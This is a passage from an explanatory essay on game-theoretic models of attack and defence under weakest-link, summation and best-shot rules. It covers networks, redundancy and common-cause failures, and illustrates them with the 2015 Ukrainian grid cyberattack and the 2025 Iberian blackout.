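The figure of 50 depends heavily on the assumption that budgets limit only average spending. If the attacker has 100 and the defender has 5,000, then in equilibrium the attacker stays away 80% of the time and otherwise spends up to 1,000 on a single target, ten times the average budget. If the attacker could never spend more than 100, a defender with 1,000 could put 100 on each target and be completely safe, assuming that ties go to the defender. A defender with less than 900 could match an attack of 100 at no more than eight targets,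 so an attacker who chose a target at random would succeed at least 20% of the time. With fixed budgets, the defender therefore needs between nine and ten times the attacker's budget for 90% safety.

Fixed budgets don't always favour the weakest-link defender. If both sides have exactly 100, the attacker can divide its whole budget randomly among the targets. The defender would have to match that division exactly to hold every target, so its chance of success falls from 5% to zero.

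The contest rule also matters. Kovenock and Roberson describe a 1958 result by Lawrence Friedman for summation under the lottery rule with fixed budgets. Neither side needs to randomize, both divide their budgets in proportion to the targets' values, and the defender keeps X/(X + Y) of the total value. In a weakest-link system with equal targets, even spending is again best for both sides, and all n targets hold with probability [X/(X + Y)]ⁿ. With equal budgets and ten targets, that probability is about 0.1%.

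The next table shows how many times the attacker's budget a defender of ten targets needs for a 90% result.

| Rule | Auction rule, average budgets | Auction rule, fixed budgets | Lottery rule, fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 50 | 9 to 10 | 94 |
| Summation | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Best-shot | 0.5 | 0.5 or less | 0.26 |

The three rules rank in the same order in every column, but the gap between weakest-link and summation ranges from about twofold to tenfold. Average budgets seem reasonable for a criminal group that can save up for one large attack or choose among many victims over a year. They are less realistic for defenders, because locks and firewalls usually stay in place from one day to the next. Fixed budgets fit a single confrontation in which neither side can bring in more resources.

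### Shares of value and chances of survival

Keeping 50% of the value under summation is a different kind of result from a 50% chance of survival under weakest-link. Their averages are comparable if the ten separate targets are together worth as much as the single system, one breach of that system destroys all its value, and the defender cares only about the average loss.

With budgets fixed at 500 for the defender and 100 for the attacker, a summation defender keeps 90% on average. In one equilibrium, the attacker picks two clinics at random and splits the 100 randomly between them, while the defender groups the clinics into five pairs and splits 100 between the two clinics in each pair. The attacker takes one clinic on average, but takes at least one about 85% of the time. If the same clinics formed a weakest-link system and both sides played the same way, the system would survive only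 about 15% of the time.

A 90% result under weakest-link means losing everything one time in ten. A hospital group that could survive losing one clinic but not all ten would prefer the summation result, although the average loss is the same. But even if the clinics are physically separate, their losses might not add up, because the group might lose its licence after a single leak at any of them. Kovenock and colleagues make a similar point about terrorism, where separate targets can form a weakest-link system because one spectacular attack achieves the terrorists' political aim.

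### When effort is costly

The same comparison is possible when both sides can keep the money they don't spend. The company with four servers stood to lose 200 from a breach, while the intruder stood to gain 40. Under the lottery rule, the company's payoff in the weakest-link equilibrium derived earlier was about 32.

Now suppose the company isolates its servers from each other, so each is worth 50 to the company and 10 to the intruder. Kovenock and Roberson show that when values add up and spending at one target doesn't affect the cost of spending at another, the conflict splits into separate contests. In each contest, the company spends 6.9 and the intruder 1.4. The server holds with probability 5/6, and the company's payoff is 34.7. For all four servers, the payoff is 139, the same as for a single server worth 200.

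Each server also held with probability 5/6 in the weakest-link system. The company does better after isolating the servers because a breach costs less and it spends less on defence. In the weakest-link system, it spent 16.1 on each server, since every server protected the full 200 whenever the other three held.

In a best-shot version, each server has a complete copy of the company's data, and the intruder gains 40 only by destroying all four copies. The equilibrium is the same as in the weakest-link version, but with the roles swapped. The intruder gives up 14 times out of 15, the company spends only about 1 on each server, and at least one copy survives 98% of the time.

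| Rule | Value kept on average | Company's spending | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| Summation | 167 | 28 | 139 |
| Best-shot | 196 | 4 | 192 |

Under the auction rule, the company's payoffs would be 40, 160 and 190. The company would gain by separating the servers if doing so cost less than about 107 under the lottery rule, or 120 under the auction rule.

A defender may also have a limited budget and other uses for the money. Kovenock and Roberson work out this case for summation. Suppose the targets are worth 200 in total to each side, the lottery rule applies, and the attacker has only 8 to spend. A defender with 100 would spend just 32, enough to keep 80% of the value, because another unit of defence would save less than it costs.

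They also consider a defence that protects every target at once. Suppose each of ten clinics is worth 20 to both sides, and the auction rule applies. A central monitoring service costs 30 and provides 10 units of protection at every clinic. Buying the same protection separately for each clinic would cost 100. The service raises the defender's expected payoff from zero to 70 and leaves the attacker's at zero.

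### Losses that speed up, level off or jump

Losses often don't add up exactly. When a few clinics close, patients can go to the others, but when most close, the rest can't cope, so each closure does more harm than the one before. In other cases, losses level off. After a thief has stolen half of a company's customer records, the company's reputation may be so bad that further thefts make little difference. The whole loss may also occur at once when the number of targets hit reaches a threshold, such as a majority.

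To see how the shape of the losses affects the defence, suppose an attacker spends a separate random amount from 0 to 20 on each of ten clinics. A defender with 100 units could put 20 on each of five clinics, protecting those fully and abandoning the rest, or put 10 on each of the ten, giving every clinic a 50% chance of surviving. The defender loses five clinics on average either way, but the number is always exactly five under the first plan and varies under the second. The table gives the average loss when losing all ten clinics counts as a loss of 100.

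| How losses grow | Five clinics made safe | All ten partly protected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: each clinic costs 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Accelerating: k lost clinics cost k² | 25 | 27.5 |
| Levelling off: k lost clinics cost 100 − (10 − k)² | 75 | 72.5 |
| Threshold: everything is lost if six clinics fall | 0 | 38 |
| Threshold: everything is lost if five clinics fall | 100 | 62 |

If damage accelerates as more clinics are lost, the defender does better by concentrating on some clinics, because this rules out the worst cases. If damage levels off, the defender does better by spreading the defence, which keeps some chance of losing very little. Weakest-link is the extreme case of levelling off, since losing the first clinic does all the damage, and best-shot is the extreme case of acceleration, since there is no damage until the last clinic is lost.

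With a threshold, the best plan depends on whether the group has enough units to reach it. Suppose a majority of the ten clinics, at least six, must hold. With 120 units, the group can make six clinics safe and ignore the other four. With 60, it can make only three safe, which is too few. Spreading the 60 units over all ten clinics gives a 4.7% chance that six or more hold, compared with 1.6% if the group divides them among six.

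These calculations assume that the attacker's plan stays the same. A defender who concentrates still has to choose the protected clinics at random, so that the attacker can't exploit a fixed choice. The advantage of concentration also depends on the auction rule. Under the lottery rule, the first units at a target add the most protection, which favours spreading even in a best-shot system.

Damage can also accelerate within a single target. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) studies how a commander should distribute units to cause the greatest enemy losses when each extra unit at a battlefield does at least as much damage as the one before, up to a saturation point. Accelerating damage favours concentrating units, but saturation limits how many are worth sending to one battlefield. Suppose u units at a battlefield cause losses of u², and units beyond the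 fourth add nothing. A commander with six units does best to send four to one battlefield and two to another, for losses of 20. Sending three to each of two battlefields causes losses of 18, and sending two to each of three causes 12. The model covers only the commander's choice, not how a defender would respond.

### Winning a majority

Kovenock and Roberson report how much each side spends on a target under the lottery rule with costly effort, when both sides need a majority of the targets. If a majority is worth w to each side, each spends w/4 times the probability that the target is pivotal. A target is pivotal if the others are evenly split, so that whoever wins it wins the majority.

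If w is 200, each side spends 50 when there is one target. With three, each target is pivotal half the time, so each side spends 25 on every target, or 75 in total. With five, the total is 94, and each side expects a profit of only 6. With seven, the total would be 109, more than the 100 each side can expect to win. Each side then chooses an amount at random, spends that amount on every target, and expects no profit. If the values of the targets added up to 200, each side would spend 50 in total, however many targets there were.

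Under the auction rule, researchers have solved the majority game only for three targets. If both sides have the same fixed budget, the summation equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the majority game. Neither side can outspend the other at all three targets, so each wins either one or two. Raising the average number of targets won therefore means raising the chance of a majority.

More targets also help the side that is stronger at each one. In *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, Klumpp and Konrad (2018) study a series of battles in which each side has a fixed budget and the first to win a majority wins the whole conflict. Their model allows several contest rules, including the lottery rule. In equilibrium, each side gives every battle the same share of its original budget, whatever the score, because the benefit of saving resources for a decisive last battle is exactly offset by the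 risk that the conflict ends before they are used.

Under the lottery rule, a side with twice the other's budget wins each battle with probability 2/3. It wins a best-of-three conflict 74% of the time, a best-of-five 79% of the time and a best-of-21 94% of the time, and the probability approaches 100% as the number of battles grows. Adding targets therefore helps the richer side under a majority rule, whereas it hurts the defender under the weakest-link rule and helps the defender under the best-shot rule.

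This advantage can disappear if both sides have some strength at every target in addition to what their budgets provide. Klumpp and Konrad give an example in which each side has one free unit in every battle, and their budgets are 3 and 1. As the number of battles grows, the budgets add less to each one, and the richer side's chance of winning falls towards 50%.

### Targets that matter in combination

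The number of targets lost may not determine the damage, because some combinations of targets matter more than others. In *Systems defense games*, Shubik and Weber (1981) assign a value to every set of targets that might survive. They then calculate how much each target adds, on average, to the value of the other targets that survive. If the outcome at each target isn't too sensitive to small differences in spending, both sides should divide their budgets in proportion to these averages.

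Shubik and Weber illustrate this with three missile sites. The defence is worth nothing if two or more sites are lost, 1 if only the first and second survive, 2 if only the first and third do, 3 if only the second and third do, and 4 if all three do. If each site has a 50% chance of surviving an attack by equal forces, the third site contributes 2 on average. It adds 2 if only the first survives with it, 3 if only the second does, 3 if both do and nothing if neither does, and these four cases are equally likely. The same calculation gives 1 for the first site and 1.5 for the second. Both the attacker and the defender should therefore assign two ninths of their forces to the first site, three ninths to the second and four ninths to the third.

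The defender may also have money to make the sites harder to destroy. The first investment should go to the third site, which contributes the most. As that site becomes safer, all the sites' contributions change and the others become worth strengthening too. If this budget is very large, the three sites receive nearly equal shares.

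## Systems that mix the rules: redundancy, chains of steps and shared flaws

Few systems follow one rule throughout. A hospital needs electricity, a computer network and a patient database, and losing any one of them stops its work. But the electricity may come from any of three generators, and the database may have several copies. The hospital is then a weakest-link system in which some parts are best-shot systems.

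### The exposure index

Kovenock and Roberson solve the attack on such a system under the auction rule, with costly effort on both sides. The defender must hold every part. To measure how many ways there are to bring the system down, they add up

- the number of targets in each weakest-link part
- 1/n for each best-shot part with n targets

Their example has five parts in a row. Three are weakest-link parts with two targets each, and two are best-shot parts with five targets each. Exposure is 2 + 2 + 2 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 6.4, so the ten redundant targets together contribute only 0.4.

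Redundant targets count for so little because the defender can guard just one, secretly chosen at random, while the attacker has to win all five. If the defender puts 8 units on one target, the attacker doesn't know which one it is and so must spend more than 8 on each, or over 40 in total. To make an indispensable target equally expensive to attack, the defender would have to spend 40 on it.

Suppose success is worth vA = 40 to the attacker and survival is worth vD = 400 to the defender. The attacker stays away with probability 1 − 6.4 × 40/400, or 36%. It attacks each of the six indispensable targets 10% of the time and each redundant part 2% of the time. Half of all attacks succeed, as in the game with four servers, so the system survives 68% of the time. The defender's payoff is vD minus exposure times vA, or 400 − 6.4 × 40 = 144.

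If the defender duplicates each indispensable target, each pair contributes ½ to exposure, which falls to 3.4. The attacker then stays away 66% of the time, the system survives 83% of the time, and the defender's payoff rises to 264. Each duplicate adds 20 to that payoff. A third copy of the same target would add only 6.7, and a fourth 3.3. If all copies cost the same, the defender should give every indispensable target one spare before giving any of them a second.

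Redundancy can also reverse which side sometimes gives up. If survival is worth only 200, the defender of the original system leaves all of it undefended 22% of the time and has an expected payoff of zero. With the duplicates, the defender always defends and has an expected payoff of 64, while the attacker stays away 32% of the time.

These gains depend on the two copies being separate targets. If a single attack can defeat both, the pair counts as one target and exposure stays at 6.4.

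### One intact route is enough

Some systems nest the rules the other way round. A convoy needs only one open road from the depot to the port, but every bridge on that road must stand. Paarporn and Marden call this kind of path defence "Best-shot of Weakest-link". To stop the convoy, the attacker must destroy at least one bridge on every road.

Their example has three routes, each with four points, or nodes. If the routes share no nodes, the defender can pick one route in secret and guard its four nodes. The attacker has to attack three nodes, one on each route. Exposure is 4/3, the number of nodes on a route divided by the number of routes.

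Exposures combine like electrical resistances. If the defender must hold every part, the exposures of the parts add, like resistors in series. If holding any one part is enough, they combine like resistors in parallel, so the reciprocal of the total is the sum of the reciprocals. When budgets limit only average spending, the General Lotto formula gives the odds, with the attacker's budget multiplied by the total exposure. The table shows four cases with equal budgets.

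| Layout | Exposure | Chance that a route stays open |
|---|---|---|
| One route of four nodes | 4 | 12.5% |
| Three separate routes of four nodes | 1.33 | 37.5% |
| Three routes of four nodes with one node in common | 2 | 25% |
| Eight separate routes of four nodes | 0.5 | 75% |

In the third row, the common node adds 1 to exposure, and the three separate stretches of three nodes together add another 1. A single bridge that all the routes cross therefore removes half the benefit of having three routes instead of one.

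The same method shows that protection against accidents can differ from protection against attacks. Suppose the owner of a road with four bridges can build either a second road with four more bridges or a duplicate beside each existing bridge. If each bridge fails by accident 10% of the time, a route stays open 88% of the time with the second road and 96% of the time with the duplicates, because drivers can switch bridges at every crossing. But with either design, an attacker has to destroy two bridges to close the route, and the defender has to guard four to keep it open. Exposure is therefore 2 for both, and the duplicates are no better than the second road against an attack.

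### Keeping a network connected

A defender may care about the whole network and not just one route. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, study a defender who wants all the surviving nodes to be able to reach each other. A minimal cut set is a group of nodes whose loss splits the network, with no smaller group inside it whose loss would do the same. The defender must hold at least one node in every minimal cut set. Each set is therefore a best-shot part, and if no two sets overlap, exposure is the sum of 1/n over all of them.

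In every equilibrium of this kind, the attacker strikes at most one minimal cut set. The defender guards at most one node in each such set, and the guarded nodes keep the network connected even if the attacker destroys the unguarded ones.

A star network, in which every outer node is linked only to a central hub, has an exposure of 1 because the hub is its only minimal cut set. In a ring, the attacker has to destroy two nodes that aren't neighbours, but there are many such pairs, and in the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson construct, the defender has to guard every node. A ring of n nodes has an exposure of n/2. When vD is 10vA, the attacker leaves the star alone 90% of the time and a ring of six nodes 70% of the time. The star would compare less favourably if the defender also cared about losing outer nodes.

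In *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017), the value to the defender of each surviving piece of the network grows faster than the piece's size, for example with the square of its number of nodes. The defender moves first and pays a fixed cost for each node it makes completely safe. The attacker sees which nodes are safe and pays a fixed cost for each node it removes.

The best defence in their model either protects every node or uses a minimal "transversal", a set with at least one node from each cut set in some collection. As attacks become more expensive, the best number of nodes to protect can fall and then rise again. In their example of a star with a hub and three outer nodes, protection costs 3.5 per node and the intact network is worth 4² = 16. The defender protects all four nodes if an attack costs less than 1, none if it costs between 1 and 5, only the hub if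 it costs between 5 and 13, and none if it costs more than 13.

If each node has a separate owner, the incentives that Hirshleifer found under different rules appear together. One protected node is enough to secure a cut set, so each owner is tempted to leave protection to the others in the set. But protecting one cut set is useless if another has no protected node, so owners also need to trust each other. Dziubiński and Goyal show that the resulting loss can be very large.

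They also prove that adding a link can leave the defender worse off. Suppose a group of connected computers is worth the square of its size, protecting a computer costs the defender 3, and removing one costs the attacker 4. Two separate pairs are worth 8 in total, and the attacker leaves them alone because removing a computer would destroy only 3 of that value. If a link joins the pairs into a row of four, the row is worth 16, but the attacker can remove a middle computer and leave groups of one and two, worth 5 in total. Protecting all four would leave the defender with 16 − 12 = 4, and protecting only some would leave less. The defender therefore does best by protecting none, and ends up with 5 instead of 8. As with the extra dyke through the middle of Anarchia, it can be worth keeping the parts of a system separate.

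More links can seem helpful under a different measure of success. Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden (2023), in *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, measure success by the share of links that still work. A link works only if the nodes at both ends hold, so each link is a small weakest-link system, and the losses from broken links add up. The paper solves the game for bipartite networks, in which the nodes form two groups and every link runs from one group to the other. Stars and lines are bipartite, as are rings with an even number of nodes.

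The defender keeps the same share of links on every bipartite network, equal to the chance of holding a weakest-link system of two targets. With equal budgets, that share is 25%. The attacker picks one of the network's two groups of nodes and spends on each node in proportion to its links, which threatens every link exactly once. A triangle has no such group, so the attacker must take two of the three nodes to break all the links. Aghajan and colleagues prove that the defender can do at least as well on any network as on a bipartite one, and their simulations suggest that denser networks are easier to defend.

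The two papers reach different conclusions about links partly because they study different outcomes. A new link can raise the share of links that survive and still make an attack on the network more worthwhile. The result for bipartite networks also depends on budgets being fixed only on average. Aghajan and colleagues give an example in which each side has exactly 6 units and ties go to the attacker. The attacker can break every link in a star by putting all 6 units on the hub, but can be sure of breaking only two of the six links in a ring of six nodes.

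### Several kinds of attack on one target

A single target can be a weakest-link system if attackers can choose how to attack it. A company may have to withstand malware, floods of traffic that overload its servers, and attempts to trick its staff, each of which requires a different defence. *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden, 2025) models this by giving each side a separate average budget for each type of attack. The defender holds a target only by winning on every type.

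The solution is to divide the attacker's budget by the defender's for each type and add the ratios. The sum, R, replaces the single budget ratio Y/X in the General Lotto formula, so the defender keeps 1 − R/2 of the value if R is at most 1 and 1/(2R) otherwise.

Suppose the attacker has 10 units for each of three types of attack. A defender with 50 units for each type has an R of 0.6 and keeps 70% of the value. If the defender splits the same total into 70, 70 and 10 units, R rises to 1.29 and the share falls to 39%, because the stronger defenses against two types don't make up for the weak defense against the third.

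If the attacker is stronger in one type, the defender should put more into that type, but a smaller share than the attacker does. Suppose the attacker has 90 units for one type and 10 for another, and the defender has 400 to divide between them. The best division is proportional to the square roots of 90 and 10, which gives 300 and 100 and keeps 80% of the value. Matching the attacker's proportions, with 360 and 40, keeps 75%, as does an equal split.

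Some defences work against more than one type of attack. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* studies a defender with a specialist resource, which stops only the first of two attack types, and a general one, which works against both. In one of its examples, the attacker has 3 units for the first type and 1 for the second, and the general resource is 80% as effective as the specialist one against the first. If the defender has 2 specialist units and 4 general ones, using the general resource only against the second type protects the system 29% of the time. Using 45% of it against the first type instead raises this to 38%.

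The paper proves that its formula is exact for two types of attack. For five types, it gives upper and lower limits on the defender's chance of success, which differed by less than 0.00000003 in a numerical test.

### An intrusion as a chain of steps

An attacker may also need several successes in a row to compromise one target. Someone who wants to steal a hospital's records may have to get a password, log in, gain administrator rights, find the right server and copy the data unnoticed. If any step fails and the hospital responds, the theft fails. The steps therefore form a best-shot system for the defender, even if the hospital's servers form a weakest-link system.

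In a long chain of steps, a modest improvement at every step makes a large difference to the result. If an intrusion has ten steps and the intruder passes each one 90% of the time, the intrusion succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If the intruder passes each step 99% of the time, the intrusion succeeds 90% of the time.

The defender has this advantage only if a failed step ends the intrusion. An intruder whose failure goes unnoticed can try again. If the tries are independent, one extra try at each step raises the chance of passing it from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing the chain from 35% to 90%. An intruder who must restart the chain after each failure but gets three attempts in all succeeds 72% of the time. Adding an alarm that detects failed attempts therefore makes a locked door much more valuable.

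Many separate ways in can also cancel the benefit of a long chain. If a network has ten offices, each with its own chain of ten steps, and access to any office is enough, the network is a weakest-link system whose parts are chains. An intruder who tries every office succeeds 99% of the time.

If the roles in the earlier siege game are reversed, so that the intruder has to win every battle, the result under the auction rule is even more favourable to the defender. With ten battles, the intruder gives up at the start unless success is worth more than nine times as much to the intruder as stopping it is worth to the defender. On this theory, long intrusions should hardly ever happen, but the game assumes that both sides see the result of each battle before the next one, and intruders usually try to keep the defender from knowing there is a battle at all.

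The steps may also be less independent than they look. If the same stolen password works at all ten steps, the intruder has only one obstacle, and the chance of success is 90% again.

### When parts fail together

The stolen password is an example of a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an operator. Such failures can help or harm the defender, depending on the rule.

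Suppose a system has a hundred targets, each with a 1% chance of a breach. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If all the targets share a flaw and are always breached together, that chance is only 1%. The expected number of breaches is one in both cases. A weakest-link defender is much better off with the shared flaw, because one breach is already as bad as a hundred.

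A shared flaw hurts a best-shot defender. Three backups that each fail 10% of the time will all fail 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent. If a shared flaw causes the failures, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third backups add no protection.

Under summation, a shared flaw leaves the average loss unchanged but makes very large losses much more likely. If a hundred clinics each face a 1% chance of a breach, the average is one breach whether or not they share a flaw. The chance of ten or more breaches is less than one in ten million if the breaches are independent, but a fully shared flaw creates a 1% chance of losing all hundred clinics.

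Parts often share some flaws but not others. In the next table, each part's total chance of failure stays the same, but the share that comes from a common flaw varies.

| Share of failure chance from a common flaw | Weakest-link: at least one of 100 targets falls | Best-shot: all three backups fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 60% | 1.1% |
| Half | 40% | 5.0% |
| All | 1% | 10% |

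A small overlap in the causes of failure hardly helps the weakest-link defender but makes losing every backup about eleven times as likely. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, there is a 1% chance of losing every backup, however many are added.

The table assumes a fixed chance of failure, which is reasonable for accidents. But an attacker may look harder for a flaw if it opens a hundred clinics instead of one. If the extra attention raises the chance of a breach from 1% to 5%, the average loss under summation rises from one clinic to five. This matters less in a weakest-link system, where one breach already gives the attacker everything. A 5% chance of a breach is still far better for the weakest-link defender than a 63% chance.

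When a system mixes the rules, it can be best to standardize some parts and vary others. Suppose a hospital needs both power and data, and has three backups for each service, each of which fails 10% of the time. If all six backups are independent, the hospital loses at least one service 0.2% of the time. Now suppose it buys one power backup and one data backup from each of three suppliers, and each supplier's two products always fail together. Each service still has three independent backups, but the two services now fail at the same time, so the hospital loses at least one of them only 0.1% of the time. If it instead bought all three power backups from one supplier and they always failed together, it would lose power 10% of the time.

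### Guards who rely on each other

Backups can also become less reliable when they are people. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models a team whose members each check a system for errors. If all of them miss an error, the system crashes and each is punished. Checking carefully takes effort, and each new member gives the others a reason to be less careful.

An extra checker makes a crash less likely if and only if the marginal cost of care rises quickly enough, more than doubling when a checker halves their chance of missing an error. In Varian's summation example, it exactly doubles, so an extra administrator doesn't change the chance of a crash.

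An extra guard can do harm. Suppose that keeping the probability of missing an error down to m takes a guard 2(1 − √m) units of effort, and that the guard would expect 4 units of punishment if the error were sure to be missed. A guard working alone chooses to miss 6% of errors. In the equilibrium where two guards behave alike, each misses 40%, and both miss the same error 16% of the time. More errors are missed by everyone because each guard is much less vigilant, even though the guards' mistakes are still independent.

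Cheng's model assumes that the guards care only about their punishment and that nobody monitors their effort. An employer who tests guards individually, for example by planting errors for them to find, could remove much of the incentive to relax.

### What counts as one part

All these calculations depend on how finely an analyst divides the system. A server adds 1 to exposure if the analyst treats it as one target, but 10 if the analyst treats it as ten components that must all work. One could therefore object that the index, and even the choice of rule, reflects the analyst's diagram more than the system itself.

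Some changes in how a system is described don't affect the analysis. In Kovenock and Roberson's game, all the weakest-link parts can be combined into one, or split into parts with one target each, without changing the game. Every indispensable target still counts once. For accidents, a target can also be divided further if the probabilities are adjusted to match. A server that works 90% of the time might consist of ten components that each work 99% of the time, since 0.99^10 is about 90%. Giving each component the original 90% would be a mistake, because the server would then seem to work only 35% of the time.

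When there is an attacker, splitting a target into ten components can change the game by creating a separate contest for each one. This happens if the attacker can strike each component separately and money spent protecting one does nothing for the other nine. If a single firewall protects all ten, they should count as one target. The objection is therefore a good reason not to simply count the boxes on a diagram, but the index still has a clear meaning once the analyst has established which parts need separate protection. This may be hard in practice, and two careful analysts could disagree.

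The rule can also change with the scale of the description. A hospital's three generators form a best-shot system. The hospital is a weakest-link system if it needs all of power, data and staff. A region with ten hospitals may be closer to summation, as long as the remaining hospitals can take the patients when one closes. But if all thirty generators depend on the same fuel depot, the depot is an indispensable target for the whole region, and an analyst who looks at one hospital at a time could easily miss it.

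Repair time matters as well. Suppose a generator runs for 90 days on average before it breaks down, and repairs take 10 days, so it is out of service 10% of the time. The table shows the effect of halving the repair time, assuming that three generators break down independently.

| Repair time | All three needed: time without enough power | One needed: time without power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 27% | 0.1% |
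| 5 days | 15% | 0.015% |

Faster repairs nearly halve the time without enough power when all three generators are needed, and cut the time without power to about a seventh when one is enough. They also help against deliberate attacks. A saboteur who can disable one generator a week can put all three out of service at once only if repairs take more than two weeks.

Recovery time also affects whether a failure of one part is a failure of the whole. If a warehouse's ordering system stops for an hour, the warehouse loses about an hour of sales, and losses from several such stoppages add up. An hour without power in an operating theatre could kill a patient. If a thief publishes a hospital's patient records, repairing the servers quickly doesn't make the records private again.

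## Which rule fits power grids, finance and information systems

To choose a rule for a real system, an analyst needs to know how the loss grows as more parts fail, what the parts share, and how soon service returns. Summation fits when harm is proportional to the number of breaches, weakest-link when nearly all the harm comes with the first breach, and best-shot when nearly all of it comes with the last.

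Accidents, like attacks, are useful evidence. A power grid that suddenly loses a generator reacts in the same way whether the cause was a hacker or a faulty switch. But an attacker can choose when to strike and which parts to disable together, so a long record without a disaster is weaker evidence about attacks than about accidents.

### The N−1 standard

Transmission grids carry power over long distances at high voltage. Their operators try to keep them running after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. This is the N−1 standard, where N is the number of elements. Under the European Union's legal definition, on EUR-Lex, the elements still in operation must handle the loss without exceeding safe operating limits.

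Whether a grid meets the standard depends on its load. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and the lines in service share the load equally. Each line can carry 100 units and switches off automatically above that.

| Load on each line at the start | After one line fails | After two lines fail | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 on each | 90 on the last line | Best-shot |
| 60 | 90 on each | 180 on the last line, which switches off | Survives any one loss |
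| 70 | 105 on each, so both switch off | No lines left | Weakest-link |

The same three lines can therefore be a best-shot system at night and a weakest-link system on a cold evening. The N−1 standard rules out the bottom row. A grid in the middle row is safe at first, but after one failure it is in danger until operators reduce the load or bring other equipment into service.

Independent failures in a power grid seldom happen close enough together to matter. Suppose a grid has a hundred elements, each fails once a year on average, and operators need half an hour after each failure to make the grid secure again. A second failure would then occur within that half hour about once every 21 months, and many of these pairs would be harmless. However, an attacker with access to two important elements can switch off both at once.

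Cascades also defeat the standard. Each loss makes conditions worse for the remaining elements, until their protective devices switch them off. The EU rules call the loss of a single element an "ordinary" contingency, and several simultaneous losses from a common cause an "exceptional" one. An "out-of-range" contingency covers simultaneous losses without a common cause, as well as very large losses of generation. A cascade fits none of these definitions neatly, because its losses come one after another and each helps to cause the next.

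### Separate outages in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, which deliver electricity locally from the transmission grid. The attackers entered the companies' networks remotely and opened circuit breakers. The three attacks occurred within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The US government identifies the attackers as Russian state hackers.

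The losses at the three companies added up. The first estimate, based on one company's figures, was that about 80,000 customers had lost power, and the total rose to 225,000 once the outages at the other two were known. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, lists at least 27 disconnected substations but describes that figure as too low; one company alone had reported 30. Neither account describes an outage at one company that spread to another. Attackers also broke into three other organisations without disrupting their operations.

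The three companies used different control systems, so the attackers had to learn how to operate each one. E-ISAC and SANS estimate that the attackers had been inside the networks for more than six months. But they reused some of their preparation, using the same type of malware at all three companies and loading the same malicious software onto communication devices at many substations. The harm grew roughly in proportion to the number of companies attacked, while the effort required probably grew more slowly.

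Power came back within hours because staff switched to manual operation. The attackers had tried to slow the recovery by erasing computers, disabling the devices that pass commands to substations, and scheduling a shutdown of backup power supplies. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. If harm under summation is the number of customers multiplied by the hours without power, doubling the length of every outage does as much harm as doubling the number of customers affected. E-ISAC and SANS rate the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outages were short and affected only a small share of the country's consumers.

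### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The official inquiry had 49 members from European grid operators and regulators, and ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, published its findings. ENTSO-E's board chair told reporters that nothing pointed to a cyberattack, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun.

The problem was excessive voltage. Alternating current moves some energy back and forth without delivering it to anyone. Engineers call this reactive power, and voltage rises if too little equipment absorbs it. A generator that switches off to protect itself from high voltage also stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for all the others. The table combines the timings in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, with those in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

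| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice, and the measures that calm them raise the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly, while large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Generators near Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Generators near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Generators in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
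| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Power Magazine puts the generation lost in the first 78 seconds at more than 2,500 MW. The whole load then lost power, a total of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal according to Digital Substation, an engineering website. The early losses were about 8% of that load. The continental grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, which is more than the early losses, so it could have replaced the missing power, but it could not control the voltage.

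Automatic defences cut off some customers' power as intended, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation and could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Operators could have absorbed more reactive power with devices called shunt reactors, but only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage, and had to reconnect them by hand.

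The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed generators that did not control voltage as required or disconnected too early, and concluded that events had "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It had an obvious interest in this explanation. The inquiry confirmed both failings but found no single root cause. It also pointed to the manual reactors and to Spanish rules that let voltage rise almost to the level at which generators were allowed to disconnect. Other rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when their output fell, whatever the voltage.

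Who was most at fault matters little for classifying the blackout. The generators all depended on the same network voltage, and a partial loss became total within seconds. But Spain's grid is not always a weakest-link system, since generators often disconnect without causing a blackout. The inquiry's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented this cascade. As with the three lines, the number of losses the grid can withstand depends on operating conditions.

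The blackout stopped near the French border. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Once the lines to France had disconnected, the border worked much like the dyke through the middle of Anarchia. Operators later drew power through the connections with France and Morocco to restart parts of the Spanish grid.

Recovery partly followed the best-shot rule. A region could restart with its own generators or take power from a neighbour, and several regions needed a neighbour's power after their own restart failed. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m. Phone system failures at distribution and generating companies slowed the work in many places at once.

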